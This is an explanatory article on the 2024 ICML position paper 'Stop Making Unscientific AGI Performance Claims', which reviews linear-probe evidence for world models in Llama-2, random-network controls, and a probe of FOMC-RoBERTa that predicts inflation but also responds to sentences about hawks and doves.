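# "Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims": the 2024 position paper by Altmeyer and colleagues

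## The claim that a language model contains a map of the world

*Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* is a position paper that Patrick Altmeyer, Andrew Demetriou, Antony Bartlett and Cynthia Liem of Delft University of Technology presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2024. They argue that finding meaningful patterns inside a model is not evidence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system able to do the wide range of intellectual tasks people can. Much simpler models that nobody mistakes for AGI contain such patterns too. Their main example is a 2023 study in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology extracted a map of the world from the language model Llama-2.

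### Activations and probes

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The list has 4,096 entries in the smallest Llama-2 model, which has 7 billion parameters, and 8,192 in the largest, which has 70 billion. If we treat the list as coordinates, every input corresponds to a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, called the model's latent space.

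None of the numbers comes with a label. To find out whether they carry information about longitude, say, researchers fit a linear probe: a weighted sum of the activations, with the weights chosen so that the sum comes out as close as possible to the true longitude. The usual recipe is ridge regression. Put the activations in a matrix A, with one row per place, and the true coordinates in a matrix Y. The probe is a matrix of weights W, its predictions are AW, and ridge regression picks the W that minimises

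‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The solution is

W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

where I is the identity matrix. The first term of the sum penalises wrong predictions and the second penalises large weights, with λ setting the exchange rate between them. The penalty matters because a probe with 8,192 weights per coordinate can memorise a good deal of its training data.

As a toy example with invented numbers, suppose each place has only one activation, −2 for New York, 0 for London and 4 for Tokyo. Their longitudes are roughly −74, 0 and 140 degrees. AᵀA is then the sum of the squared activations, 20, and AᵀY is the sum of each activation times its longitude, 708. With λ at zero, the weight is 708/20, or 35.4. If Delhi, which was not used in the fitting, has an activation of 2, the probe predicts a longitude of 70.8 degrees east, compared with a true value of about 77. With λ at 4, the weight falls to 29.5 and the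 prediction for Delhi to 59 degrees east.

Researchers score a probe out-of-sample, on data they did not use to fit it, as in the Delhi example. They usually report R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. If the score is good, the property can be decoded from the activations, but the model may or may not use it. Researchers add the probe themselves and fit it using the true coordinates of the training places.

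### The map in Llama-2

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) asks whether language models have a world model, an internal representation of how the things described in the data are arranged or behave. Authors differ on how much a world model requires, and much of the later dispute is about this definition. Gurnee and Tegmark took the question "as literally as possible" and looked for a map of the world.

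Gurnee and Tegmark compiled six lists of names. The longest contains 39,585 places around the world, including cities, lakes and basilicas, each with a Wikipedia article that had received at least 5,000 views over three years. Two more lists cover places in the United States and New York City. The other three pair names with dates: historical figures with their years of death; songs, films and books with their release dates; and *New York Times* headlines with their publication dates. They ran each name through Llama-2, a family of models from Meta with public weights. In the basic setup, the name had no other text around it. They saved the activations at every layer for the name's last token, by which point the model has processed the whole name. Then they fitted a ridge probe on some of the names and tested it on the rest.

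| List | Names | R², Llama-2-7b | R², Llama-2-70b |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 |

These are out-of-sample scores at 60% of the model's depth. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network barely helped (on world places, the largest model's score rose from 0.911 to 0.926), which Gurnee and Tegmark take as strong evidence that the activations encode the information linearly. Asking the model for the latitude and longitude before giving the name made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name reduced accuracy by a surprising amount.

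An R² of 0.911 for the whole world is weaker evidence of a map than it seems, because most of the variation in longitude across the globe lies between countries. A probe that placed every location in the middle of its country would already score well. Gurnee and Tegmark point out this problem themselves. Suppose the model has one direction in latent space for "is in France", another for "is in Japan" and so on, but no other geographic information. A probe could multiply each label by that country's latitude and add up the results. The plot would look like a very good map, even though all its geometry came from the probe.

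They refitted the probe with one country left out and tested it on that country. They measured the proximity error, which is, for each place, the share of all places whose predictions land nearer to its true location than its own prediction does. Chance is 0.5. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the average error on world places rose from 0.071 in the ordinary split to 0.164 when the probe had seen nothing from the country, which is clearly worse but still far better than chance. For New York with a borough left out, the error reached 0.433, close to chance. The error rose least for dates, from 0.115 to 0.119 for historical figures when a whole century was left out.

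On the plots, the left-out countries tended to appear in the right direction from the others but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this "weak evidence" that the model has some geometry of its own, which the probe must convert into human coordinates. They concede that a hierarchy of yes-or-no labels, some broader than countries, could produce the same result.

That concession looks more important now than it did in 2023. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reran the world-places analysis with static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers, one per word, that record which other words a word tends to appear with. No network processes the name, yet the vectors still gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, against 0.88 to 0.91 for Llama-2. Llama-2's lead came mostly from sorting places into the right country; within a country, every method ordered places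 poorly. A network with random weights can also score well above zero. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports an R² of 0.988 for latitude in a trained model of Manhattan's intersections, and 0.534 in the same architecture with random weights. Gurnee and Tegmark's result for Llama-2 is therefore well above what word association gives, but it is a much better guide to which country a place is in than to where in the country it lies.

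### Whether the model uses the map

Gurnee and Tegmark write in their methods section that good out-of-sample prediction "does not imply that the model actually uses these representations", but they later offer some evidence that it does.

Gurnee and Tegmark searched Llama-2 for individual neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe, and found several that each track latitude, longitude or date, across both cities and landmarks. The model had been trained only to predict the next token. Gurnee and Tegmark count these neurons as very strong evidence that Llama-2 has learned features of space and time and that it "makes use of" them. The neurons support the first claim better than the second, because a neuron can correlate with longitude even if the model doesn't use that information.

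The experiments in their appendix test more directly whether the model uses this information. In one, they gave Llama-2-7b the title and creator of a famous work followed by "was written in 19", and set a single time neuron to a series of fixed values. The predicted decade changed for the song, the film and the book they tried. In another, they set single neurons to zero and looked for the Wikipedia passages where the model's predictions worsened most. Zeroing one space neuron made the model worse at predicting words such as "Europe" in a sentence calling Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes there. Zeroing another mostly worsened predictions of the letter codes that classify climates.

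The time experiment provides causal evidence, though on a small scale. The space experiments provide weaker evidence. Gurnee and Tegmark list only the ten passages where disabling each neuron hurt the model's predictions most, and a neuron that helps predict climate codes may have nothing to do with coordinates. They did not turn a space neuron up or down to see whether the model would place a city somewhere else. They also ran all these experiments on the smallest Llama-2 model, whereas the well-known map came from the largest.

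Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tried altering the locations that two other language models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo, represented for cities. In an example given in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), they pushed the model's activations towards or away from the values that their probe associated with Tokyo's true coordinates. This changed performance on both next-word prediction and a task that needed geography. The 2025 paper objects that Chen and colleagues scored answers against the true geography, when a model trained only to predict text should be tested on which answer is probable. Even so, the result makes it hard to maintain that decodable geography never affects what a model does, though it doesn't show whether or how Llama-2 uses the geography decoded from it.

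### What people said about it

Gurnee and Tegmark made stronger claims on X than in their paper. According to a transcription by zogwarg, a user of the forum awful.systems, Gurnee announced "a literal map of the world inside the activations of Llama-2". Tegmark wrote that language models "aren't mere stochastic parrots" and that Llama-2 contains a detailed model of the world, "quite literally". The linguist Emily Bender and colleagues introduced the parrot phrase in a 2021 paper to describe a language model that recombines word patterns without grasping meaning. Bender replied that being able to overlay something on a map does not make it a world model.

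The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote the longest early reply, *muddles about models*, in October 2023, when the thread had 1.6 million views. He has little doubt about the results but rejects the conclusion, writing that "correlations aren't causal, semantic models." He points out that the published map puts dozens of cities in the Atlantic, and that researchers had been extracting rough geography from text with far cruder tools since at least 2009. Gurnee and Tegmark cite the same earlier work but say it covered a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations.

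The best argument in Marcus's post comes from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. He proposes asking the model for the distance between a city that the probe places in the ocean and one that it places correctly. If the answer does not follow from the misplaced position, the model is not using that map, and Davis would bet at very long odds that it isn't. This is a good test, but a failure could mean either that the model does not use its map or that the probe recovers the map inaccurately. Davis also complains that the map runs from −180 to 180 degrees without representing that the two ends meet. This complaint is weaker, because Gurnee and Tegmark chose that scale when they fitted the probe, so the flaw is at least partly a result of their choice.

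Marcus grants that much depends on the meaning of "model". *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) defines a network as containing a world model if some simple function, such as a linear one, maps its internal state onto a simplified copy of whatever produced the data. Further conditions rule out trivial cases. A successful probe meets most of this definition. Marcus and Davis want a model that the system can use to answer new questions, and a probe alone cannot show that it has one.

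Gurnee and Tegmark later softened their text. The first version, as Marcus quotes it, says that language models learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models". The revision speaks of "preliminary evidence" and says that the models "possess basic ingredients of a world model". It adds that such maps and timelines are not in themselves a causal world model, and that Gurnee and Tegmark "conjecture, but do not show" their role in a larger one. Barenholtz quotes a slightly softer wording from 2024, which contrasts superficial statistics with "more coherent and grounded representations" instead of "literal world models".

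Neither the study nor Tegmark's post claims AGI, which is awkward for a critique with AGI in its title. The critique's fairest targets are the inference from a decodable map to the conclusion that the model is "not a parrot", and the excitement that followed.

### From blog post to position paper

Altmeyer addressed that step in a blog post, *Spurious Sparks of AGI*, dated 7 February 2024. He describes the post as the starting point for the paper, although it already links to the finished preprint. He is "surprised that people are surprised". If a model's abilities come from patterns in its training data, he asks, where else would that information be but in the parameters?

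*Against Spurious Sparks*, the preprint by Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues, is dated 8 February 2024. It works through several small demonstrations, one of which uses made-up sentences about birds, hence the subtitle "Dovelating Inflated AI Claims". The blog post and the preprint both print the ridge formula with the inverse on the wrong factor. This is presumably a typo, because that version would require inverting a matrix that isn't square. Altmeyer and colleagues posted a revision under the present title in May and showed the poster at ICML on 24 July.

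The title and the thesis both hardened between the preprint and the ICML version. In the preprint's abstract, Altmeyer and colleagues write that human-interpretable patterns in latent spaces "should not be a surprising outcome". In the ICML version, they write that such patterns "cannot be seen as evidence in favor of AGI", which is a stronger claim and needs more support. They remained favorable to probing throughout. Altmeyer takes "no issue" with the methods behind the map, calls the findings interesting, and considers this kind of research important for understanding opaque models. Altmeyer and colleagues recall that researchers first proposed linear probes for monitoring models and diagnosing their faults, and they would like to see probes used that way again.

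## Patterns in an untrained network, in bond yields and in a small growth model

Altmeyer and colleagues support their thesis with four demonstrations, three of which involve no language model. In each of those three, they find meaningful patterns in a system that nobody would credit with understanding, and ask why the same finding in Llama-2 should be more impressive.

### An untrained network that already had the coordinates

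Altmeyer and colleagues took Gurnee and Tegmark's list of world places and kept the 4,217 that lie in the top ten countries of the FIFA football rankings (Argentina, Brazil and eight European countries). For each place they built a row of 500 numbers. Ten are real features, including the place's longitude and latitude with some noise added. The other 490 are random and represent everything in a language model's training data that is unrelated to geography.

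They fed these rows into a network with one hidden layer of 400 units, whose weights they set at random and never trained. Each unit computes its own randomly weighted sum of the 500 inputs and maps it to a value between 0 and 1. Then they fitted a ridge probe to the activations for 3,374 of the places, predicted the coordinates of the other 843 and plotted the predictions on a map. They give no R² and concede that the fit "certainly is not perfect", but conclude that the random layer contains representations useful for the task.

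Random mixing scrambles information without destroying much of it, so a probe should be able to recover longitude from an untrained network by undoing the mixing. If the units only added their inputs, without squashing the result, 400 random mixtures of 500 inputs would preserve on average 80% of the squared length of any given direction among the inputs, including the direction for longitude.

The noise is also mild. Each coordinate enters as

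0.5 × coordinate + 0.5 × ε, with ε drawn from N(0, 5)

The paper doesn't specify whether 5 is the variance or the standard deviation of the noise, but an early version of the code, which Altmeyer posted on GitHub in January 2024 as pat-alt, labels it the standard deviation. Buenos Aires, for example, has a longitude of −58.4. If the noise is 3, the input is −27.7, and doubling that gives −55.4, which is 3 degrees off. Doubling the input always gives the true coordinate plus the noise, so anyone can typically get within about 5 degrees without a network or a probe, which is close on a map that stretches from Argentina to Croatia.

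The early code made the test even easier than the published version does. It gave the true coordinates a weight of 0.95 and scored the probe on the same places it was fitted to. The code also solves the correct ridge equation, so the misprinted formula, which is still in the ICML version, probably didn't affect the results.

Altmeyer and colleagues justify the design by pointing out that Llama-2's training data included Wikipedia, and so very probably included coordinates. That is true, but Gurnee and Tegmark gave Llama-2 only a name as input. The spelling of "Split" doesn't indicate that the city lies at 16 degrees east, so the model must have learned any such information during training and retrieved it when it processed the name, which the untrained network could not do.

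### Bond yields

The second demonstration uses the yield curve, which plots the interest rate on government bonds against their maturity, the time until the government repays them. Economists watch its level (the average yield) and its slope (the 10-year yield minus the 3-month yield). A steep curve tends to go with a growing economy and an inverted one with a shrinking economy.

Altmeyer and colleagues computed the principal components of daily yields on US Treasury bonds at every available maturity. A principal component is a weighted sum of the variables in a dataset, chosen to capture as much of the remaining variation as possible. The first component closely tracks the level of the yield curve and the second tracks its slope, although nobody specified either in advance. Both components move sharply around the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, when the Federal Reserve cut short-term rates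 and the curve steepened.

An example with two maturities shows why. Suppose the 3-month and 10-year yields vary by the same amount and have a correlation of 0.9. The first principal component is then proportional to their sum, which is the level, and accounts for 95% of the variation (1.9 out of 2). The second is proportional to their difference, which is the slope, and accounts for the other 5%. Any positive correlation below 1 gives the same two components, so the result requires only that yields tend to rise and fall together. Altmeyer and colleagues agree that the components are meaningful "by construction".

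In *Spurious Sparks of AGI*, Altmeyer also runs the calculation backwards. He sets every component except the first to zero, varies the first, and reconstructs the yields, which moves the whole curve up and down. Varying the second component instead tilts the curve. This resembles what researchers do when they change an activation in a language model and watch the output, as Gurnee and Tegmark did with their time neuron, though Altmeyer doesn't draw the comparison. A simple decomposition of bond yields therefore passes the kind of test that people usually propose for going beyond correlation, which seems a more interesting result than the correlations themselves.

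The bond yield example is an imperfect analogy for the map. Level and slope are weighted sums of the yields, so anyone who has the yields can compute them in one line, but longitude can't be computed that way from the letters in a place name.

### The growth model

In an appendix, Altmeyer and colleagues address the objection that principal components aren't a neural network. They averaged the yields by quarter and trained a small network to predict growth in US gross domestic product (GDP) from them, using data up to 2018. The yields pass through a layer of 32 neurons, a bottleneck of 6 and another layer of 32, so any information the network uses to predict growth has to pass through the 6 neurons.

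Altmeyer and colleagues call the network an autoencoder, which normally means a network that learns to reproduce its own input. The network is shaped like an autoencoder, but the code in Altmeyer's blog post trains it only to predict GDP growth. This helps their case, because nobody trained the network to preserve the level or slope of the yield curve.

They then fitted a ridge probe from the six activations to the level and the slope, and found that it predicts both "reasonably well", the slope especially. They tested the probe on the same quarters they had fitted it to. This matters less with only six inputs, because six columns of pure noise would explain about 5% of the variation across 114 independent quarters. But yields drift slowly, so the quarters are far from independent, and two slow-moving series can easily match by accident. They also made no comparison with an untrained network.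 Yields vary mostly in level and slope, so six random mixtures of them would probably predict both about as well. I think this omission weakens the account of training more than it weakens the conclusion they want to draw.

They report no such comparison, so the example leaves open whether training contributed anything.

The appendix then uses the bottleneck in three regressions, each covering 114 quarters. A lower Bayesian information criterion (BIC) indicates a better balance between fit and the number of coefficients.

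| Predictors of GDP growth | R² | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the previous quarter | 0.158 | −860.4 |
| Previous growth, level and slope | 0.168 | −857.4 |
| Previous growth and one bottleneck neuron | 0.203 | −864.5 |

Level and slope are not statistically significant, while the neuron is. Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that the neuron can help "to mitigate confounding bias", but this doesn't follow. They had trained the network to predict growth in these same quarters, and from the six neurons they picked the one with the most significant effect on growth. An ordinary significance test assumes that the predictor wasn't chosen by looking at the outcome. The BIC has the same problem because it penalizes the third regression for only one extra coefficient, when the layers leading into and out of the bottleneck have 422 fitted parameters. A fair test would train the network on earlier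 quarters and run the regression on later ones. The paper's thesis doesn't depend on any of this, and Altmeyer and colleagues call the regression "a very incomplete toy model", but their conclusion over-reads a pattern, which the paper itself warns against.

### What the examples rule out

A probe can decode coordinates from the untrained network, even though that network does not understand geography. Decoding coordinates from a model is therefore not enough to show that the model understands geography.

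The ICML version makes a stronger claim, that such patterns are no evidence at all. Evidence can be useful without being conclusive, though. A fever doesn't prove that someone has malaria, but it makes malaria more likely, because people with malaria have fevers more often than people without it. The value of Llama-2's map as evidence likewise depends on how good a map one can get from a system that understands nothing, given the same inputs. Llama-2's map is worthless as evidence if the other map is just as good, but has some value if the other is much worse. The three demonstrations can't show which is true, because in all of them the inputs contain the answer or something very close to it. Researchers have since made several better comparisons, which start from the names.

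### Maps from word statistics

The static word vectors that Barenholtz tested explain a little over half of the variation in coordinates, well short of Llama-2. Part of the shortfall comes from ambiguous names, since an average of word vectors can't separate two places that are both called Santiago. Barenholtz therefore also tested vectors for whole Wikipedia articles. An algorithm fits each article's vector to predict the words around links to that article and the other articles it is linked with. These vectors gave an R² of 0.79 for both latitude and longitude. On the same places, Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, scored 0.77 and 0.81, and Llama-2-7B scored 0.89 and 0.90. For historical figures' year of death, the article vectors scored 0.80 and Llama-2-7B scored 0.82.

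The comparison favours the article vectors, because Barenholtz matched each one to the right place in advance, whereas a language model has to work out which place a name refers to. The article vectors also had a larger median error, 2,448 km against 758 km for Llama-2. Still, word associations can produce most of the headline score. For example, names of eastern places have vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", western ones to "ucla" and "purdue", and southern ones to "dengue".

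Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why word associations should produce a map. They start from a table of how much more often each pair of words occurs close together than chance would predict. Simple word-embedding methods in effect compute the principal components of this table, which is the same calculation as for bond yields, with words in place of bonds.

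Now assume that the entry for two places depends only on the distance between them. As a toy example with invented numbers, take three evenly spaced towns along a road. Each scores 1 with itself, 0.5 with a neighbour, and 0.2 if the two towns are at opposite ends:

M = [1, 0.5, 0.2; 0.5, 1, 0.5; 0.2, 0.5, 1]

Multiplying M by the vector v = (−1, 0, 1) gives (−0.8, 0, 0.8), or 0.8v, so v is an eigenvector of M and therefore one of the directions that the embedding picks up. Its entries also give the positions of the towns along the road. These positions emerge because writers mention nearby towns together more often, without anyone supplying them.

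With many places, the components become waves across the map, the slowest first, and a linear probe can add them up to recover the coordinates. Karkada and colleagues prove that the squared error falls at least as fast as r^(−1/D) for large r, where r is the number of components and D the number of dimensions. Halving this bound takes twice as many components for a timeline (D = 1) and four times as many for a map (D = 2). The proof covers evenly spaced points in word embeddings. Transformers are more complicated, but Karkada and colleagues found similar slow waves across the US states in a language model's activations.

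The pattern is also hard to remove. Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the Wikipedia statistics, and the months still formed a circle in the right order, because words like "ski" and "beach" also vary with the season.

All this supports Altmeyer and colleagues' claim that nobody should be surprised by the map. It gives less support to the claim that the map means nothing, because explaining where a map came from doesn't settle what a model does with it. Karkada and colleagues themselves write that language models develop "a form of perceptual grounding" from text, and they stress that models use such geometry in their computations.

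Barenholtz's results also give some support to both sides. He removed from Llama-2-7B's activations everything that a country label could predict, then fitted a new probe to what remained. Within countries, its predictions correlated with true latitude at 0.55, compared with 0.35 for the ordinary probe. When he also removed what static word vectors could predict, the correlation fell only to 0.46, so Llama-2 encodes some geography finer than countries that those vectors lack. But when he left out a whole continent, the probes on every representation did worse than always guessing the average. With the Americas left out, the median error in longitude for Llama-2 was 152 degrees. The probe must account for some of that failure, because it had to extrapolate to a hemisphere it had almost no examples from, but this is still a poor result for the idea that Llama-2 contains a literal map of the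 world.

### Random networks as a control

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain activity that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because the neuroscientists had deliberately not corrected for the thousands of comparisons. The 2025 paper reports the same kind of result for BERT, an older language model, with all its weights randomised. When the model was given 300 sentences from film reviews, several components of its activations correlated "significantly" with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance.

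The proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis again on many randomised copies of the network. If B is the number of copies and k is the number that score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is about 0.01. When the researchers applied this test to probes for sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none differed significantly from the random copies. Presumably a random network preserves enough information about the words in a review for a probe to tell whether the review is positive. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test.

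Altmeyer and colleagues also ran the test on Gurnee and Tegmark's place names, using Pythia-160m, a model more than forty times smaller than the smallest Llama-2. They randomised its layers but kept the trained token embeddings, the lists of numbers the model starts with. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. After the random layers it was about 0.38, and after the trained layers it was slightly higher than 0.38. By the last layers this small difference came to about 25 standard deviations, because the random copies barely differ from one another.

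This is close to the control that the first demonstration needed, but the trained embeddings already carry word associations. A fully untrained model would have random embeddings too. Even a fully untrained model might score above zero, because places in the same country often share pieces of their names, such as "São" in Brazil. The trained layers matter far more in a larger model. When Barenholtz averaged Llama-2-7B's input embeddings over each name, he got an R² of 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, and the trained layers raised both to 0.88.

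*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists inferring "the network computes this" from "a probe can decode this" as a distinct error. To separate what the network worked out from what was already in the input, the probe's results have to be compared with those from copies of the network with random weights, not just with guessing. Altmeyer and colleagues ran only half of this comparison, because they tested an untrained network but no trained one on the same inputs. The 2025 paper doesn't cite them, so the two groups seem to have arrived at the use of random networks independently.

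Finding a pattern more clearly in a trained network than in a random one shows that training strengthened it, but not that the model uses it. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, tested for use in models that carry out intermediate reasoning steps as lists of numbers instead of text. (Maxime Peyrard worked on both this paper and the salmon paper, so they are not independent.) Earlier researchers had decoded what looked like a search through several paths at once from one such model, Coconut. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in a version trained on the same schedule but without the feedback loop that was supposed to produce the search. When they removed the intermediate steps, Coconut's accuracy only fell from 98.0% to 97.8% on the path-finding task, but it fell from 35.7% to 7.7% on arithmetic problems. The steps that looked like a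 search were therefore dispensable, while the model depended heavily on the ones it used for arithmetic.

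## The inflation probe that also responded to birds

In their fourth demonstration, Altmeyer and colleagues fitted probes to a language model's activations, as Gurnee and Tegmark had with Llama-2, and the probes predicted US inflation reasonably well. They then tested one of the probes on sentences about birds. Its predicted inflation rose for sentences about hawks multiplying and fell for sentences about doves dying out.

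### Predicting inflation from central-bank sentences

The model is FOMC-RoBERTa, named after the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Its developers further trained an existing language model, RoBERTa, to label sentences from the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, as hawkish, dovish or neutral. A hawkish sentence points towards tighter monetary policy, usually higher interest rates to hold down inflation, and a dovish one points towards looser policy.

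The model has about 355 million parameters, according to *Trillion Dollar Words in Julia* (2024), the abstract of a JuliaCon talk by Altmeyer. Its developers collected around 40,000 sentences from minutes, press conferences and speeches between January 1996 and October 2022, and labelled about 2,500 of them by hand. According to *LabelFusion-TS* (2026), 48% of the labelled sentences are neutral, 27% dovish and 25% hawkish. Some labels are less obvious than the definitions suggest. *Op-Fed* (2025) gives two examples that don't mention policy: a hawkish sentence about a sharp rise in yields on inflation-indexed bonds, and a dovish one about falls in employment and industrial production.

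Altmeyer and colleagues ran the sentences through FOMC-RoBERTa, which was not trained to predict inflation, and saved the activations for each sentence's first token at every layer. To limit overfitting, they reduced each layer's activations to their first 128 principal components. They then fitted ridge probes to predict consumer prices, producer prices and Treasury yields at several maturities.

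Altmeyer and colleagues scored the probes on five expanding windows. They fitted a probe on the earliest stretch of data and tested it on the next, then added that stretch to the training data and tested on the one after, and so on. Each test therefore covered a later period than the training data. They also recomputed the principal components for each window from the training data alone, so that no information from the test period leaked into training.

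Later layers usually gave smaller errors, although for long-maturity yields the errors grew again in the last few layers. The gains were small, and the predictions varied less than the real figures. This is to be expected when a probe is given one sentence at a time, since many sentences from a meeting contain little about current inflation. The sample is also effectively smaller than its 40,000 sentences, because consumer price figures are monthly and the sentences share at most 322 different values.

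For comparison, Altmeyer and colleagues fitted autoregressive models, which predict a series only from its own past. With two lags, for instance, the forecast for this month's inflation is

c + a₁ × (last month's inflation) + a₂ × (inflation the month before)

where c, a₁ and a₂ come from the training data. They allowed up to ten lags. The probes had the lower average error for most indicators, but the scores varied so much between windows that Altmeyer and colleagues concluded the probes neither significantly beat nor trailed the baseline. (The JuliaCon abstract, written to promote the software, puts it as "at least on par".)

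Economists have since had more success predicting inflation from similar text. *The Predictive Power of Fedspeak*, a preliminary paper by Hallmark and Sokol (2026), averaged RoBERTa embeddings of Bloomberg headlines about the Federal Reserve over each month and added their first ten principal components to a standard forecasting model. This reduced inflation forecast errors by 8% to 13% between October 2020 and April 2025. Averaging over a month probably helps a great deal, because it removes most of the noise in single sentences. *Word2Prices*, by Bokan, Lenza and colleagues, improved forecasts of core inflation by fitting Word2Vec, a simple method that produces static word vectors, to the European Central Bank's press statements. So central-bank language carries information about inflation, and a model as basic as the ones that yield a rough world map can extract some of it.

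### Hawks and doves

Altmeyer and colleagues argue that if the probe's success came from an understanding of the economy, its predictions should not react to sentences unrelated to consumer prices. To test this, they took the best probe on the final layer and prepared ten sentences each about rising prices, falling prices, growing numbers of hawks and shrinking numbers of doves. For example, they paired "Consumer prices are at all-time highs" with "The number of hawks is at all-time highs".

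They needed a neutral value to compare the predictions with, and used the probe's average output on random noise. A linear probe on 128 components computes

f(z) = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂₈z₁₂₈

If every z is random with a mean of zero, each term wᵢzᵢ also averages zero, so the average output is the intercept b. Altmeyer and colleagues averaged the probe's output over 1,000 random inputs, repeated this 10,000 times and took the median. They used ten million draws to estimate b, which they could have read directly from the fitted probe.

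With two components and invented numbers, let f(z) = 0.2 + 0.03z₁ − 0.01z₂. The noise baseline is 0.2. A sentence with z₁ = 4 and z₂ = 2 gets a prediction of 0.30, which is 0.10 above the baseline. If the components are centred on zero, as they usually are, the intercept b equals the average inflation in the training data. It is a sensible zero point, but it doesn't show how far predictions for ordinary sentences about football or the weather would differ from it.

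The median prediction was above the baseline for rising prices and below it for falling prices. It was also above the baseline for hawks and below it for doves, "albeit to a somewhat lower degree". The pattern was similar for producer prices and weaker for Treasury yields.

The opposite signs count in Altmeyer and colleagues' favour. A probe fitted only on central-bank text might give odd predictions for any sentence about wildlife, but that kind of error would tend to push the hawk and dove predictions the same way. Some difference between the two groups of sentences must explain the opposite signs. The direction of change is the obvious candidate, but the choice of bird could also explain them, because the hawks always multiply and the doves always dwindle. RoBERTa learned from general text before fine-tuning, and in that text "hawks" and "doves" are also names for the two camps in monetary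 policy. This double meaning may have slightly confounded the experiment. Testing sentences about dwindling hawks and multiplying doves would separate the two explanations.

### The parrot test

Altmeyer and colleagues turn this experiment into a general check, which they call the parrot test. It has three hypotheses about whether predictions differ significantly from the noise baseline:

| Hypothesis | Sentences about prices | Sentences about birds |
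|---|---|---|
| H0 (null) | No difference | No difference |
| H1 (stochastic parrots) | Difference | Difference |
| H2 (more than mere stochastic parrots) | Difference | No difference |

Altmeyer and colleagues find some evidence against H0 and none against H1. They add that rejecting both would not establish H2, because doing so is only a minimum requirement for investigating further whether a model is more than a parrot.

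Ten sentences per group are too few to establish statistical significance, as Altmeyer and colleagues acknowledge. The way they chose the sentences is a bigger problem. They wrote five in each group, had ChatGPT generate many more, ran the generated ones through the consumer-price probe and sorted them by its predictions. Then they picked another five by hand from the sorted list. They don't say that they took the ones at the top, but if they did, the selection could bias the results substantially. Even if the bird sentences had no real effect and the predictions scattered at random around the baseline, the top five of 25 would average about 1.3 standard deviations above it. Selecting the top sentences works well for finding counterexamples but not for estimating the probe's typical response.

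The sentences also vary in how irrelevant they are to inflation. Two of those about hawks contain the word "inflation" or "inflationary". "Their levels are expected to rise further" names no bird and, read alone, could easily be about prices. Several others closely copy central-bank phrasing, with a "Federal Association of Birds" that is expected to raise "barriers of entry" to bring hawk numbers back to target. The imitation is deliberate, because the test is meant to find out whether the probe responds to phrasing instead of subject. But without a comparison group of bird sentences in ordinary English, the result can't show how much of the response comes from the phrasing.

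Even if the test sentences were perfect, the fault might lie in the probe rather than the model. FOMC-RoBERTa might have one direction in its latent space for "something is rising" and another for "this is about the economy". Nearly all central-bank text is about the economy, so the second direction would barely vary, and a probe could fit that text without giving it any weight. Such a probe would respond to rising hawks even if the model correctly represented them as unrelated to the economy. More generally, Leask and Al Moubayed note that linear probes can exploit spurious correlations and lack selectivity.

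Adding some bird sentences to the training data might not fix this. The probe would have to detect "rising and about prices", which is the product of the two features, and a weighted sum cannot compute a product. Adding them would work only if the model already had a separate direction for rising prices.

A simple way to test the model itself is to check the label it gives each bird sentence. If FOMC-RoBERTa classified the sentences about hawks as neutral, it would be correct, and the fault would lie with the probe. A hawkish label would count more against the model, though it would partly reflect the training. *Op-Fed* notes that the developers selected their sentences with a keyword filter, so the fine-tuning data included few sentences on unrelated subjects.

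The test also ignores that sentences about birds moved the prediction less than sentences about prices did, which is the most informative part of the result. A partly competent system would show some sensitivity to the subject, yet H1 covers any response to birds above zero.

This makes the verdict depend on the number of sentences, so a researcher who wanted a model to pass could run a small test. Suppose price sentences move a probe by 0.5 on average and bird sentences by 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups. With ten sentences per group, the standard error is 0.16. The price effect is then about three standard errors from zero and the bird effect about a third of one, so the probe passes as more than a parrot. With 1,000 sentences per group, the standard error falls to 0.016, the bird effect is also about three standard errors from zero, and the same probe fails.

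In response to worries about the small sample, Altmeyer and colleagues write that even a handful of convincing counterexamples should make us seriously question whether probe results are evidence of real understanding. If any human annotator would call a sentence independent of prices, then "a prediction by the probe in either direction casts doubt."

The first half of this is right about the probe. One clear counterexample refutes the claim that it responds only to prices, and a larger sample wouldn't change that. A good score on central-bank text also can't establish what the probe is tracking, because "prices are rising" and "something is rising" are so hard to tell apart in that text. The second half is too strong. A probe outputs a continuous number, so its prediction for almost any sentence, even "The cat sat on the mat", will be at least slightly above or below the baseline. And a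 few errors by one probe don't show that the model lacks a representation of inflation.

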